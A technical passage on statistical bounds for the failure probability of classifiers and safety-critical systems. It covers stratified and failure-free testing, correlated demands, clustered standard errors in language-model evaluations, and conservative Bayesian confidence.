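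A cell without tests makes the ratio infinite. But no cell can contribute more than its weight to the pmi, so the assessor can add the weights of the untested cells to the bound for the rest. This is useful only if the untested weight is tiny. When there are far more cells than anyone can test, the assessor has to draw cells at random, with probability proportional to their weights. After $k$ such draws without a failure, the 95% bound is about $3/k$, however many tests the classifier passed in each cell. Without a prior, the assessor cannot exclude a classifier that gets every cell either entirely right or entirely wrong, and for such a classifier, tests after the first in a cell add no information.

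### Different profiles in testing and in use

Bishop and Povyakalo derived the ratio bound for protection systems whose mix of demands differs between testing and operation. A failure-free campaign is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure probabilities for which $\sum n_i\lambda_i$ is at most 3. In the worst case, the sum reaches 3 and comes entirely from the class of demand with the largest ratio of weight to tests, where it adds most to the overall probability of failure per demand.

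If $S$ is the largest ratio of any class's operational share to its share of the tests, the bound is $S$ times the one for matching profiles, so the $N$ tests count as only $N/S$. In the five-class example, the rarest class makes up 0.002 of the tests but 0.102 of operational demands, so $S$ is 51 and the 3,000 tests count as 59. The formula gives a bound of 0.051. A numerical calculation without the exponential approximation gives 0.040, the figure quoted in the first section. The gap is unusually large because the rarest class has only six tests.

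Running extra tests in advance can protect the bound. Suppose the share of any class might turn out to be 0.1 higher than expected. Adding 300 tests to the rarest class limits the worst bound to about 0.0023, which occurs if the share of another class, with 234 tests, increases. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps the original bound of 0.001 whichever share increases.

With the failure-free bound, a supplier with many customers can also use one campaign to support a bound for every customer's profile at once, with no correction for the number of customers. If the bound is false for any profile, $\sum n_i\lambda_i$ must be above 3, and the classifier had less than a 5% chance of passing.

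Bishop and Povyakalo also criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which sets the bound at $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum w_i^2/n_i$. This bound can be far too low when the profiles differ, although the formula resembles the variance of a weighted sum. For the changed profile it gives 0.0060, when the correct bound is 0.040. Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.00207, apparently without the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$, but their criticism holds for either figure.

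### Failure-free tests of components

One demand may involve several parts of a program, whereas each demand belongs to only one cell. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) extend the argument to systems whose software components pass separate tests. They list every minimal set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail, add up the tests of the components in each set, and take the smallest total, $N_{\min}$. The bound for the system is $\ln(1/\alpha)/N_{\min}$.

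If every component has to work, each one forms a set by itself, and the least-tested component determines the bound. With 1,000 failure-free tests of each of three such components, the 95% bound is 0.003, three times the bound from 3,000 failure-free tests of the whole system.

Redundancy helps less than a conventional calculation would suggest, because the method does not assume that units fail independently. The worst case is therefore a pair that fails on exactly the same demands. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, three units with different software vote, and the system fails if two of them fail. With 1,000 tests per unit, every pair has 2,000 tests and the bound is 0.0015. Splitting the same total into 100, 100 and 2,800 tests raises the bound to 0.015. If all three units run identical software, the bound falls to 0.001, because they can only fail together and all 3,000 tests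 count. Bishop and Povyakalo attribute this result to seeking the worst case, and their bound does not measure any real benefit of diverse software.

### Bounds after some tests have failed

With proportional allocation, the tests can still be pooled when few of them fail. If the cells differ, the total number of failures is not binomially distributed, but Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that totals well below the expected number are no more likely than under the binomial distribution with the same mean. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the pooled tests therefore remains valid. If two of the 30,000 tests fail, the 95% bound is 6.3/30,000, or 0.00021.

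Other allocations require a different method. A stratified survey samples separately from each subgroup, or stratum. Its usual interval is calculated in the same way as the Liverpool model's with known weights, and it also gives a bound of zero after a failure-free campaign. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) describes this interval and notes that statisticians have developed specialised ones for small samples. Researchers are still working on exact intervals even for two strata, the case treated in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019).

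Hoeffding's inequality, another of his results, gives a guaranteed bound for any allocation and any number of failures. One failure in cell $i$ raises the estimated pmi by $w_i/n_i$, so each test has a limited effect on the estimate. For independent tests, the inequality gives

$$u = \hat\lambda + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{n_i}} .$$

The Hoeffding bound contains Ehrenberger's expression, halved and under a square root. For the changed five-class profile, the bound after no failures is 0.055, safely above 0.040.

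The guaranteed bound is loose when failures are rare, because the inequality uses only the possible range of each result and so allows for as much scatter as a failure probability of one half would cause. For 100 equal cells with 300 failure-free tests each, it gives an upper bound of 0.0071 at 95% confidence, about 70 times the pooled bound. The next table applies several methods to the three-cell classifier, whose cells had 1, 4 and 100 failures in 1,000 tests each.

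| Method | 97.5% upper bound | Guaranteed for independent tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0086 | No |
| Sum of 97.5% Clopper-Pearson bounds | 0.0125 | Not by the cell guarantees alone |
| Clopper-Pearson bounds with the union correction | 0.0140 | Yes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0387 | Yes |

With only three cells, the union correction loosens the bound only slightly, and the result is clearly tighter than Hoeffding's inequality gives. For 100 equal cells without failures, Hoeffding's bound is tighter, at 0.0071 compared with 0.025 for the corrected sum. Bounds that adapt to the observed variance lie between these extremes. They are tighter than Hoeffding's when failures are rare, but they include an extra term for the largest effect a single test can have.

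### Stopping when the bound looks good enough

All these bounds assume that the assessor chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose the assessor wants to show with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 0.01, and plans 299 tests, which are enough if none fails. One test fails, so the assessor continues to 473, which would have been enough with one failure if planned from the start. If the pmi is really just above 0.01, the chance of a false claim at one of the two stages is 7.6% instead of 5%, and further extensions would increase it.

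A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one after each test, that hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the assessor can stop testing at any time. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two ways of building one for a weighted average. In the pooled design, the assessor draws each test from the target profile and analyses all the results as one stream. In the stratified design, the assessor keeps a separate sequence for each stratum and adds them up.

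In a simplified case with $J$ equal strata, Hait finds that the stratified bound lies at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as far from the estimate as the pooled bound, or at least ten times as far for 100 cells. A decision also needs on the order of $J$ times as many tests. In the failure-free example, the stratified bound was looser by a factor of 100 before any correction, because a failure-free bound shrinks in proportion to the number of tests rather than its square root. Hait recommends the pooled design when only one target profile matters. Separate sequences are worthwhile if the assessor has to report on individual strata or change the weights after testing.

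The choice of design also affects where to test. For a single pooled bound without failures, the best allocation is proportional to the weights. For a sum of bounds that shrink with the square root of the number of tests and depend only on the range of results, Hait shows that the allocation should be proportional to $w_i^{2/3}$, which gives heavy cells less than their proportional share. If the assessor draws tests from a profile other than the target, the bound widens with the largest ratio of target share to sampling share, which is Bishop and Povyakalo's factor $S$.

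Spertus and colleagues developed a method for election audits, which hand-check a sample of ballots from each of several strata. To reject the claim that the overall mean is at most one half, the method considers every combination of stratum means that would make the claim true. It tests each combination with the evidence from all the strata together, instead of adding separate bounds, and rejects the claim only if it can reject every combination, even the most plausible. The test statistic for a combination behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1. If the combination is true, the game does not favour the gambler, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An earlier version of the approach, in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018), combined separate results from the strata with a formula by Fisher.

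For a classifier, the corresponding claim would be that the pmi is at least 0.001, and the combinations would be all the ways of spreading that total over the cells. In simulated audits with two strata, this method usually needed fewer ballots than summed bounds, even though Spertus and colleagues favoured the summed bounds by leaving out the union correction. The search for the most plausible combination can be slow. For one set of populations with 400 ballots, dividing the search into 100 parts reduced the average sample from 400 ballots to 57 but increased the computing time from 0.3 to 20 seconds. One version of their method can handle any number of strata. But the simulations concern averages above one half, and do not show how much the method would reduce the sample needed when failures are as rare as those in a safety claim.

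### What scenario-based vehicle testing would need

Developers of autonomous vehicles often test selected dangerous scenarios instead of accumulating miles at random. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice lacks a rule for when to stop and an estimate of the remaining risk. Measuring how many kinds of scenario the tests have covered provides neither. The paper proposes estimating the probability of failure per scenario, a weighted sum over types of scenario with the same form as the pmi.

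The ratio bound gives the kind of stopping rule they ask for, as long as no test fails. For a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence, a type of scenario that makes up 2% of operation needs 60 failure-free tests, and all the types together need 3,000. Testers usually choose difficult cases within each type. The bound stays valid if these tests are at least as likely to reveal a failure as ordinary driving in that type of scenario, but that condition needs evidence. Zhao and his co-authors warn that testing selected scenarios does not always find faults more efficiently than testing random ones. Tests that concentrate on the wrong hazards can miss a fault that ordinary driving would soon expose.

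Simulation adds another uncertainty. The paper proposes checking whether failure rates estimated in simulation and on the road agree within a stated margin. In its invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two estimates agree within two percentage points is 83%, so the simulator fails a 95% requirement. The paper acknowledges that this check is weak for rare failures. A small road sample will usually contain none, so it would agree with a simulator that wrongly produces none. The paper also notes that the profile changes, for example when new roads open.

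### Errors outside the bound

A frequentist bound accounts only for chance in the test results. Of the uncertainties it omits, uncertainty in the cell weights is the easiest to include. Suppose the assessor estimated the heavy cell's weight of 0.3 by finding 300 of 1,000 logged inputs there. The 97.5% upper bound on the weight is 0.33. Combining it with a 97.5% failure-free bound gives 3.69 × 0.33/300, or 0.0041, and the union bound guarantees 95% confidence overall. The other cells are too light to affect the result. This bound is about a third higher than it would be if the weight were treated as known, and it requires logs from real use.

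Rare cells are more sensitive to a wrong profile. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a class of demand with an estimated share of 0.000001 and an uncertainty of 0.0001. That uncertainty could raise the bound about a hundredfold. If the assessor knows the size of the uncertainty, about three extra tests in that class would be enough to protect against this in a campaign of 30,000 tests.

More tests do not reveal a wrong label if the classifier makes the same mistake throughout the cell. If this happens in one of the 100 equal cells, that cell passes all 300 tests, but the pmi is at least 0.01, a hundred times the pooled bound of 0.0001. To allow for up to $k$ cells with wrong labels, the assessor would have to add $0.01k$ to the bound.

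The assumed distribution inside a cell can also be wrong. If real demands are nowhere more than $c$ times as dense as the test inputs, the cell's true failure probability is at most $c$ times its failure probability under test, so multiplying the bound by $c$ is sufficient. For images there may be no useful value of $c$. Uniform sampling around a photograph produces almost nothing but pixel noise, so it practically never generates the slightly blurred or rotated versions that may be the real demands nearby. A classifier could pass any number of such tests and still fail on those versions.

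## What if successive demands are not independent?

The bounds in the previous section need no prior, but they assume that test outcomes are independent. A run of 3,000 failure-free tests supports a 95% bound of 0.001 only if each test was a separate chance to reveal a failure, and tests that nearly repeat one another give fewer chances. Dependence also affects how failures are spread over future demands. A system with a pfd of 0.001 may fail on single demands about a thousand apart, or on a hundred in a row out of every hundred thousand, and these two patterns may have different consequences.

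### When a reset makes independence plausible

Independence is plausible for a reactor protection system because operators reset it between its rare demands. A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), collects reasons to doubt it for other systems. Inputs that cause failure often lie close together, so an input that changes slowly can stay among them for many demands. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make further failures more likely. Conditions can also get worse, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence.

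Consecutive camera frames have no such reset, but an error's cause determines whether it persists from one frame to the next. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, considers a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow disturbs the measurement, the errors in successive frames can be independent. If the car's reflective surface causes the error, it will recur in every frame.

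A conversation with a language model resets even less between turns, because the model receives the earlier turns as part of its input. A misunderstanding in the second turn can spoil every later answer. The assessor can often restore independence by choosing a larger unit, such as a whole conversation or a whole drive. This leaves far fewer units to test, and the pfd then refers to conversations or drives instead of answers or frames.

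### How many independent tests is a video worth?

Suppose the $n$ tests come in clusters of $b$, such as the frames of one video clip. Outcomes from different clips are independent, and any two outcomes from the same clip have correlation $r$. Each outcome has variance $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and each of the $b(b-1)$ ordered pairs in a clip adds a covariance of $r\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The number of failures in a clip, $K$, therefore has the variance

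$$V[K] = b\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\big[1+(b-1)r\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance with independent tests. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)r}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and adds that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for $b$ when clusters differ in size.

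The formula describes variance, and a failure-free record shows none, so using it for an upper bound needs a further step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$P(K>0) \;\ge\; \frac{E[K]^2}{E[K^2]} = \frac{b\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,[1+(b-1)r]+b\lambda}.$$

For small $\lambda$, the right-hand side is close to $b\lambda/[1+(b-1)r]$. A clip is therefore at least about as likely to reveal a failure as $b/[1+(b-1)r]$ independent tests. This makes $3/n_{\text{eff}}$ a safe 95% bound as long as the true correlation is no higher than $r$. The table applies this bound to 3,000 failure-free frames from 100 clips of 30 frames each.

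| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.030 |

Even a correlation of $r = 0.1$ makes the bound four times higher, because each frame is correlated with the 29 others in its clip. Adding frames to the same clips soon stops helping, since the effective number of tests per clip cannot exceed $1/r$.

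The correlation $r$ is hard to estimate. A campaign without failures gives no estimate of it, since every outcome is the same. The assessor has to take $r$ from an earlier version or a similar system that did fail, or assume the worst case and count each clip once. Correlation between the classifier's confidence scores is not a substitute. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment with documents, 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

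In a long recording, the correlation between frames usually fades as they get further apart, instead of staying constant within a clip. If it falls as $e^{-h/\tau}$ for frames $h$ apart, the effective sample size is about $n/(2\tau)$, according to the approximation in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). For an hour of video at ten frames per second, with a $\tau$ of 50 frames (five seconds), the 36,000 frames are equivalent to about 360 independent ones.

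Counting every comparison as if it were independent can make error estimates seem more precise than they are. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduces a dataset of aerial videos of pedestrians, counts about 607 billion possible comparisons between images and concludes that the data could support error rates down to about $1.6\times10^{-10}$. But each image appears in many comparisons, and the paper concedes that the figure would be higher if it accounted for correlated errors.

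### Clustered standard errors in model evaluations

Many language-model benchmarks also contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed using clustered standard errors for them, a technique from the social sciences. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model gets question $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small correction, the squared standard error of the error rate $\bar z$ is

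$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(z_i-\bar z)\Big)^2 .$$

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster $c$ and then squares the sum, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of $r$. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, the deviations in that cluster tend to have the same sign, and the standard error grows.

Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from the published ratios, using the cluster formula with average cluster sizes.

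| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by naive error | Effective sample size | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would give the same strength of evidence) is nearly three times as large. So the number of questions alone is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

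Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were answers to new questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the lowest correlation, twenty ratings would be equivalent to only 1.89.

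Researchers have since built clustering into their tools and benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes clustered standard errors from evaluation results. *CapMem* (2026), a benchmark with 1,000 questions about 75 videos, accounts for clustering with a bootstrap that draws whole videos with all their questions.

The clustered standard error is a problem for safety claims because it is zero when there are no failures and unreliable when failures occur in only a handful of clusters, even if there are thousands of questions.

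### Failures that come in runs

A simple model of dependence between successive demands is a Markov chain with two states, success and failure, in which the chance of failing depends only on the previous outcome. Salako and Zhao use a version that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd $\lambda$ and the probability $q$ that a failure follows a failure. Let $a$ be the probability that a failure follows a success. The overall failure rate stays constant only if

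$$\lambda = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\lambda(1-q)}{1-\lambda}.$$

The correlation between successive outcomes is $(q-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. It is zero if $q$ equals $\lambda$, positive if failures tend to cluster, and negative if they tend to be spread out. The average run of failures lasts $1/(1-q)$ demands.

The system completes a mission of $N$ demands without failure if it succeeds on the first and then never moves from success to failure:

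$$P(\text{no failure in } N) = (1-\lambda)(1-a)^{N-1}.$$

Changing $q$ changes this probability but not the long-run failure rate. In every row of the next table, the pfd is 0.001 and the mission lasts 1,000 demands.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average run of failures | Chance of no failure | Chance of at least ten failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 37% | about $10^{-27}$ |
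| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 1% |

If a single failure is fatal, clustering makes missions safer at the same pfd because the failures are concentrated in fewer missions. But if only a long run of failures does harm, assuming independence can make the danger look negligible when it is not. A vehicle that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably find them in the next, but missing them for ten frames may leave no time to brake. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulated driving that the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect on collisions than the overall detection rate. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

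The same clustering weakens the evidence from a continuous test. With $q$ = 0.9, a system enters a run of failures only a tenth as often as an independent one with the same pfd, so it is much more likely to pass the test. After 3,000 consecutive passes, the 95% bound on the pfd is about 0.01 instead of 0.001. A failure-free record of length $n$ gives about as much evidence as $n(1-q)$ independent tests, or 300 here. For estimating a failure rate from a record of the same length that contains failures, the effective number would be only about 158.

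The two effects of clustering cancel when predicting whether a failure-free run will continue. The chance that it continues depends only on $a$, and a failure-free record limits $a$ directly. After 3,000 consecutive passes, $a$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, whatever the value of $q$. The system then has at least a 37% chance of handling the next 1,000 demands without failure, as long as demands in use follow one another in the same way as the tests.

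An assessor who draws single frames at random from many separate drives gets nearly independent tests and a valid bound on the pfd per frame. But frames sampled this way don't show how often misses occur in a row, so the assessor needs unbroken sequences to assess the danger of ten consecutive misses.

### What a small doubt about independence does

In practice, the assessor rarely knows $q$. Salako and Zhao therefore treat both the pfd and $q$ as uncertain and apply conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the worst posterior result among all priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs. In their earlier paper, the assessor supplies four beliefs before testing:

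- a full prior density $f(x)$ for the pfd;
- a probability $\phi_1$ that successive outcomes are negatively correlated;
- a probability $\phi_2$ that they are positively correlated;
- enough confidence in the required bound $u$, but not too much, so that the prior probability of a pfd below $u$ lies between $\phi_1$ and $1-\phi_2$.

The assessor does not have to say how strong the correlation might be, or for which values of the pfd it occurs. After $n$ failure-free tests, the theorem gives the lowest possible posterior confidence in the bound as

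$$\frac{1}{1+Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{\int_u^1 L_+(x)f(x)\,dx}{\int_0^u L_-(x)f(x)\,dx}.$$

The numerator of $Q$ is the weight of the unacceptable pfds and the denominator is the weight of the acceptable ones. For most values of $x$, both $L_+$ and $L_-$ equal $(1-x)^n$, the usual probability of passing independent tests. The worst prior departs from this in two places:

- Above $u$, it assigns the probability $\phi_2$ to an interval of pfds with perfect positive correlation. A system of this kind does the same thing on every demand, so it passes all $n$ tests with probability $L_+ = 1-x$, however large $n$ is.
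- Below $u$, it assigns the probability $\phi_1$ to an interval where a failure never follows a failure. The chance of passing is then $L_- = (1-2x)^{n-1}/(1-x)^{n-2}$, slightly lower than with independence.

Each interval lies where the change in correlation affects the chance of passing most.

Salako and Zhao plotted the result for a required bound of 0.0001, three Beta priors with a mean of 0.0001, and 5% doubts in each direction. The prior confidence in the bound was 60%, 63% and 83%. In all three cases the conservative confidence at first stayed close to the confidence under independence, then reached a peak and fell towards zero. It stayed close for longest with the prior that started at 83%. Evaluating the theorem for the Beta(1, 10,000) prior gives these figures:

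| Failure-free tests | Confidence in the bound, assuming independence | Lowest confidence with 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

In the last row, a million passes counterintuitively leave the assessor much less confident than none, because the tests count against every independent system with a pfd above zero, including the good ones. A pfd of 0.00001 is well within the requirement, but an independent system with this pfd has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing a million tests. A perfectly correlated system with a pfd of 0.0002 passes them with probability 0.9998, so it becomes the more probable explanation as the number of passes grows.

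Salako and Zhao use perfect correlation to represent defects in the test campaign, although it seems unlikely for software. The test generator may produce only easy demands, or the oracle may miss failures. Either defect would make a poor system appear to succeed on every test demand, however long testing continued.

For reliable systems, only the possibility of positive correlation matters. Allowing for negative correlation has no visible effect. When the pfd is small, two failures in a row are already very unlikely under independence, so ruling them out barely changes the chance of passing.

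### When the prior is only partly known

The follow-up paper no longer requires a full prior for the pfd. The assessor gives a probability $\theta$ that the pfd meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than the required bound $u$, and the doubts $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. The assessor may also state a value below which the pfd cannot lie. Because $\phi_1$ hardly matters without failures, write $\phi$ for $\phi_2$. If $\phi$ is no more than $1-\theta$, the lowest confidence after $n$ passes is very nearly

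$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\phi)(1-u)^n + \phi(1-u)} .$$

The first term in the denominator represents a system that just meets its goal. The second and third represent systems that just miss the requirement, with independent demands in the second and perfectly correlated demands in the third. Only the third term does not shrink as $n$ grows.

Salako and Zhao give a case with 100,000 failure-free tests and an engineering goal of 0.00001. Under independence, the 99% bound is 0.000047. A prior belief of 70% that the system meets its goal, the value they use in a nuclear example, reproduces this figure. With that belief, the formula gives the following bounds:

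| Prior probability of positive correlation | 99% upper bound on the pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000047 |
| 0.1% | 0.000052 |
| 0.2% | 0.000062 |
| 0.25% | 0.000080 |
| 0.3% | 0.13 |

As the doubt $\phi$ grows, the bound changes little until $\phi$ reaches $\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n/99$, where it jumps by a factor of more than a thousand. Above this threshold, the possibility of perfect correlation is enough by itself to prevent 99% confidence in any small bound. For a doubt of 0.35%, Salako and Zhao print a bound of 0.1, while the formula gives 0.26, but both are too large to be useful. The threshold is 0.26% after 100,000 tests, and further testing lowers it.

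The outcome is better if the system might contain no faults at all, which can be a reasonable belief about a simple nuclear protection system. The goal $\varepsilon$ is then zero, and a fault-free system passes any number of tests with certainty. The confidence rises with testing and levels off at

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\phi(1-u)} .$$

With a 70% prior belief that the system is fault-free, confidence can reach 99% only if the doubt is below about 0.7%. Such a prior belief is not justified for most classifiers. Salako and Zhao exclude it for self-driving vehicles because the software relies on imperfect machine learning.

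Their vehicle example concerns fatal events per mile. The required bound is $10^{-8}$, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, and the engineering goal is $10^{-10}$. Without any fatal events, doubt about independence again eventually undermines confidence. With a few fatal events, confidence can eventually approach certainty, because a mixture of failures and successes is impossible under perfect correlation. Each additional failure greatly increases the number of miles required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the doubts are strong enough, no amount of driving helps. For example, when the failures are isolated and $\phi_2$ is at least as large as $\theta$, the lowest confidence remains zero.

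In the Klotz model, a single number controls how strongly both failures and successes cluster, so one failure among many successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation. An assessor still shouldn't hope for a failure, because a real oracle that misses nine failures in ten can still report one, and that report does not show that the other results were right. Salako and Zhao list other limits of the model: the type of correlation never changes, only the previous outcome matters, and all failures count as the same kind.

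A known, moderate correlation is much less harmful than a small chance of perfect correlation. With a known $q$ of 0.9, the frequentist bound for a failure-free record rises tenfold. In the case with 100,000 tests, a 0.35% chance of perfect correlation leaves no useful bound. Evidence that excludes extreme values of $q$ is therefore more useful than additional tests. If the assessor could rule out values of $q$ above 0.99, the last term in the formula would shrink with testing, and the 99% bound in this case would be about 0.0003. Ruling out values above 0.9 would lower it to 0.00006.

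Restarting the system and choosing a new situation after every short block of tests would support such a limit for failures that persist because of the system's state or surroundings. A fault in the oracle or test generator would remain after every restart, so the assessor has to check those two separately, for instance by planting known failures to see whether the oracle detects them.

### Nine substances or 267 calls?

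Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *More Agents, More Reliable?* how much the choice of unit can matter for language models. They studied a system that reads a page about a chemical substance from the European Chemicals Agency and returns the official hazard statements. They submitted nine substances ten times each to GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and also combined the answers by majority vote. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors, leaving 267.

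A demand in this system is one substance, so repeated calls about the same substance are not new demands. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. The failures were strongly clustered. All 30 of Qwen's came from three substances, which it got wrong every time, and all seven of Gemini's came from one substance. GPT-5-mini made no errors.

Their main calculation nevertheless treats every call as independent. They then repeated it counting each substance as one test, which a model fails if it fails most of its runs on that substance. Both versions assume that 20% of future substances have one hazard statement and 80% have more.

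| System | Envelope for the pfd, calls as tests | Envelope for the pfd, substances as tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0005–0.036 | 0.004–0.335 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.082–0.126 | 0.119–0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.339–0.377 | 0.327–0.564 |
| Majority vote | 0.036–0.062 | 0.048–0.407 |

The envelope for the voted system becomes almost fourteen times wider. When we count the evidence by substance, we cannot tell whether voting is better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

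Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a posterior mean for each of 32 sets of prior settings and reported the lowest and highest as an envelope. For the vote, they combined the models' envelopes. The width of these envelopes therefore shows how much the answer depends on the prior but leaves out sampling uncertainty, so they are not credible intervals, and even 0.407 is not an upper bound with a stated confidence.

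If GPT-5-mini's 90 correct calls were independent random demands, the 95% frequentist upper bound on its pfd would be 0.033. If the nine substances it got right were treated as the independent demands instead, the bound would be 0.28. Strictly, neither figure applies, because the researchers chose the substances by hand instead of drawing them at random.

The choice of unit also affects conclusions about how the models fail together. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run for the substances with several hazard statements, though about three shared failures would be expected if they failed independently. This is weak evidence about whether the models share errors, because Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, the chance of no overlap is then 4/7, or 57%. If the calls were treated as independent tests, that chance would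 be only about 2%, which would suggest that the models tend to fail on different substances.

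## How much do shared errors across cells change the bound?

Correlated demands weaken the tests as evidence, while correlated errors between cells matter later, when the assessor adds the variances of the cell estimates as if their errors were uncorrelated.

### Similar cells and shared errors

Neighbouring cells often have similar failure probabilities, because the same network handles all of them and its weak spots are usually larger than a cell. This similarity alone does not invalidate the sum. Suppose all 100 equally weighted cells of a classifier have a failure probability of 0.01, and the assessor runs 300 independent tests in each. Each estimate then differs from 0.01 only by chance in its own 300 tests, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.0006, as the formula gives.

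Conversely, cell estimates can share an error even if the cells' true failure probabilities are unrelated, as with the sampling routine that never produces blurred images.

In a Bayesian model, similarity between cells causes shared error if the prior doesn't account for it. Suppose again that there are 62,500 equal cells, each with an independent Beta(1, 999) prior and a true failure probability of 0.002. Each prior counts as 1,000 imaginary tests, so after $n$ real tests of a cell, the prior has a weight of $1000/(1000+n)$ in that cell's posterior mean. The priors therefore pull every cell's estimate down towards the prior mean of 0.001, and the posterior variance doesn't include this shared error.

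| Tests per cell | Posterior mean of the pmi | 97.5% upper bound | True pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001500 | 0.001507 | 0.002 |
| 9,000 | 0.001900 | 0.001903 | 0.002 |
| 99,000 | 0.001990 | 0.001991 | 0.002 |

More tests bring the estimate closer to the truth, but the stated uncertainty is so small that the bound is still too low after six billion tests.

Nuclear engineers call this problem state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Two pumps of the same type may fail independently, but an analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for both.

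To use invented numbers, suppose the analyst's distribution for the failure probability $q$ is lognormal, with a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.01. Its mean is 0.0027. If a system fails only when both pumps fail, treating the two probabilities as independent unknowns gives a mean system failure probability of $0.0027^2$, or 0.000007. But both pumps have the same unknown $q$, so the correct mean is

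$$E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + V[q] = 0.00005,$$

which is seven times higher.

Shared uncertainty across cells widens the spread of their sum but doesn't change its mean. If 62,500 cells share a single failure probability with a mean and standard deviation of 0.001, the pmi also has a standard deviation of 0.001. If the cells instead have independent priors with the same mean and standard deviation, the standard deviation of the pmi falls to 0.000004.

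### Where the shared errors come from

In the Liverpool model, one density fit supplies all the weights, so neighbouring weights are too high or too low together. Some of this error is random and depends on which data points the assessor happened to collect.

The rest comes from the smoothing. Suppose demands are concentrated in a horizontal band across the square, normally distributed around the middle with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 widens the band to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.22, which makes the density in the middle, and so every weight there, too low by a factor of 2.2. The bootstrap does not reveal this error, because every resampled fit has the same smoothing. Cross-validation offers some protection, since it would normally result in a narrower kernel for such data.

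Weights must also sum to one, which forces some of their errors to have opposite signs. If the failure probability is the same in every cell and the assessor has rescaled the weights to sum to one, these errors cancel completely:

$$\sum_i \hat w_i\lambda = \lambda .$$

Errors in the weights affect the total only to the extent that failure probabilities differ between cells. The variance formula still adds a positive term for every weight, so leaving out the covariances between these errors makes the bound too wide.

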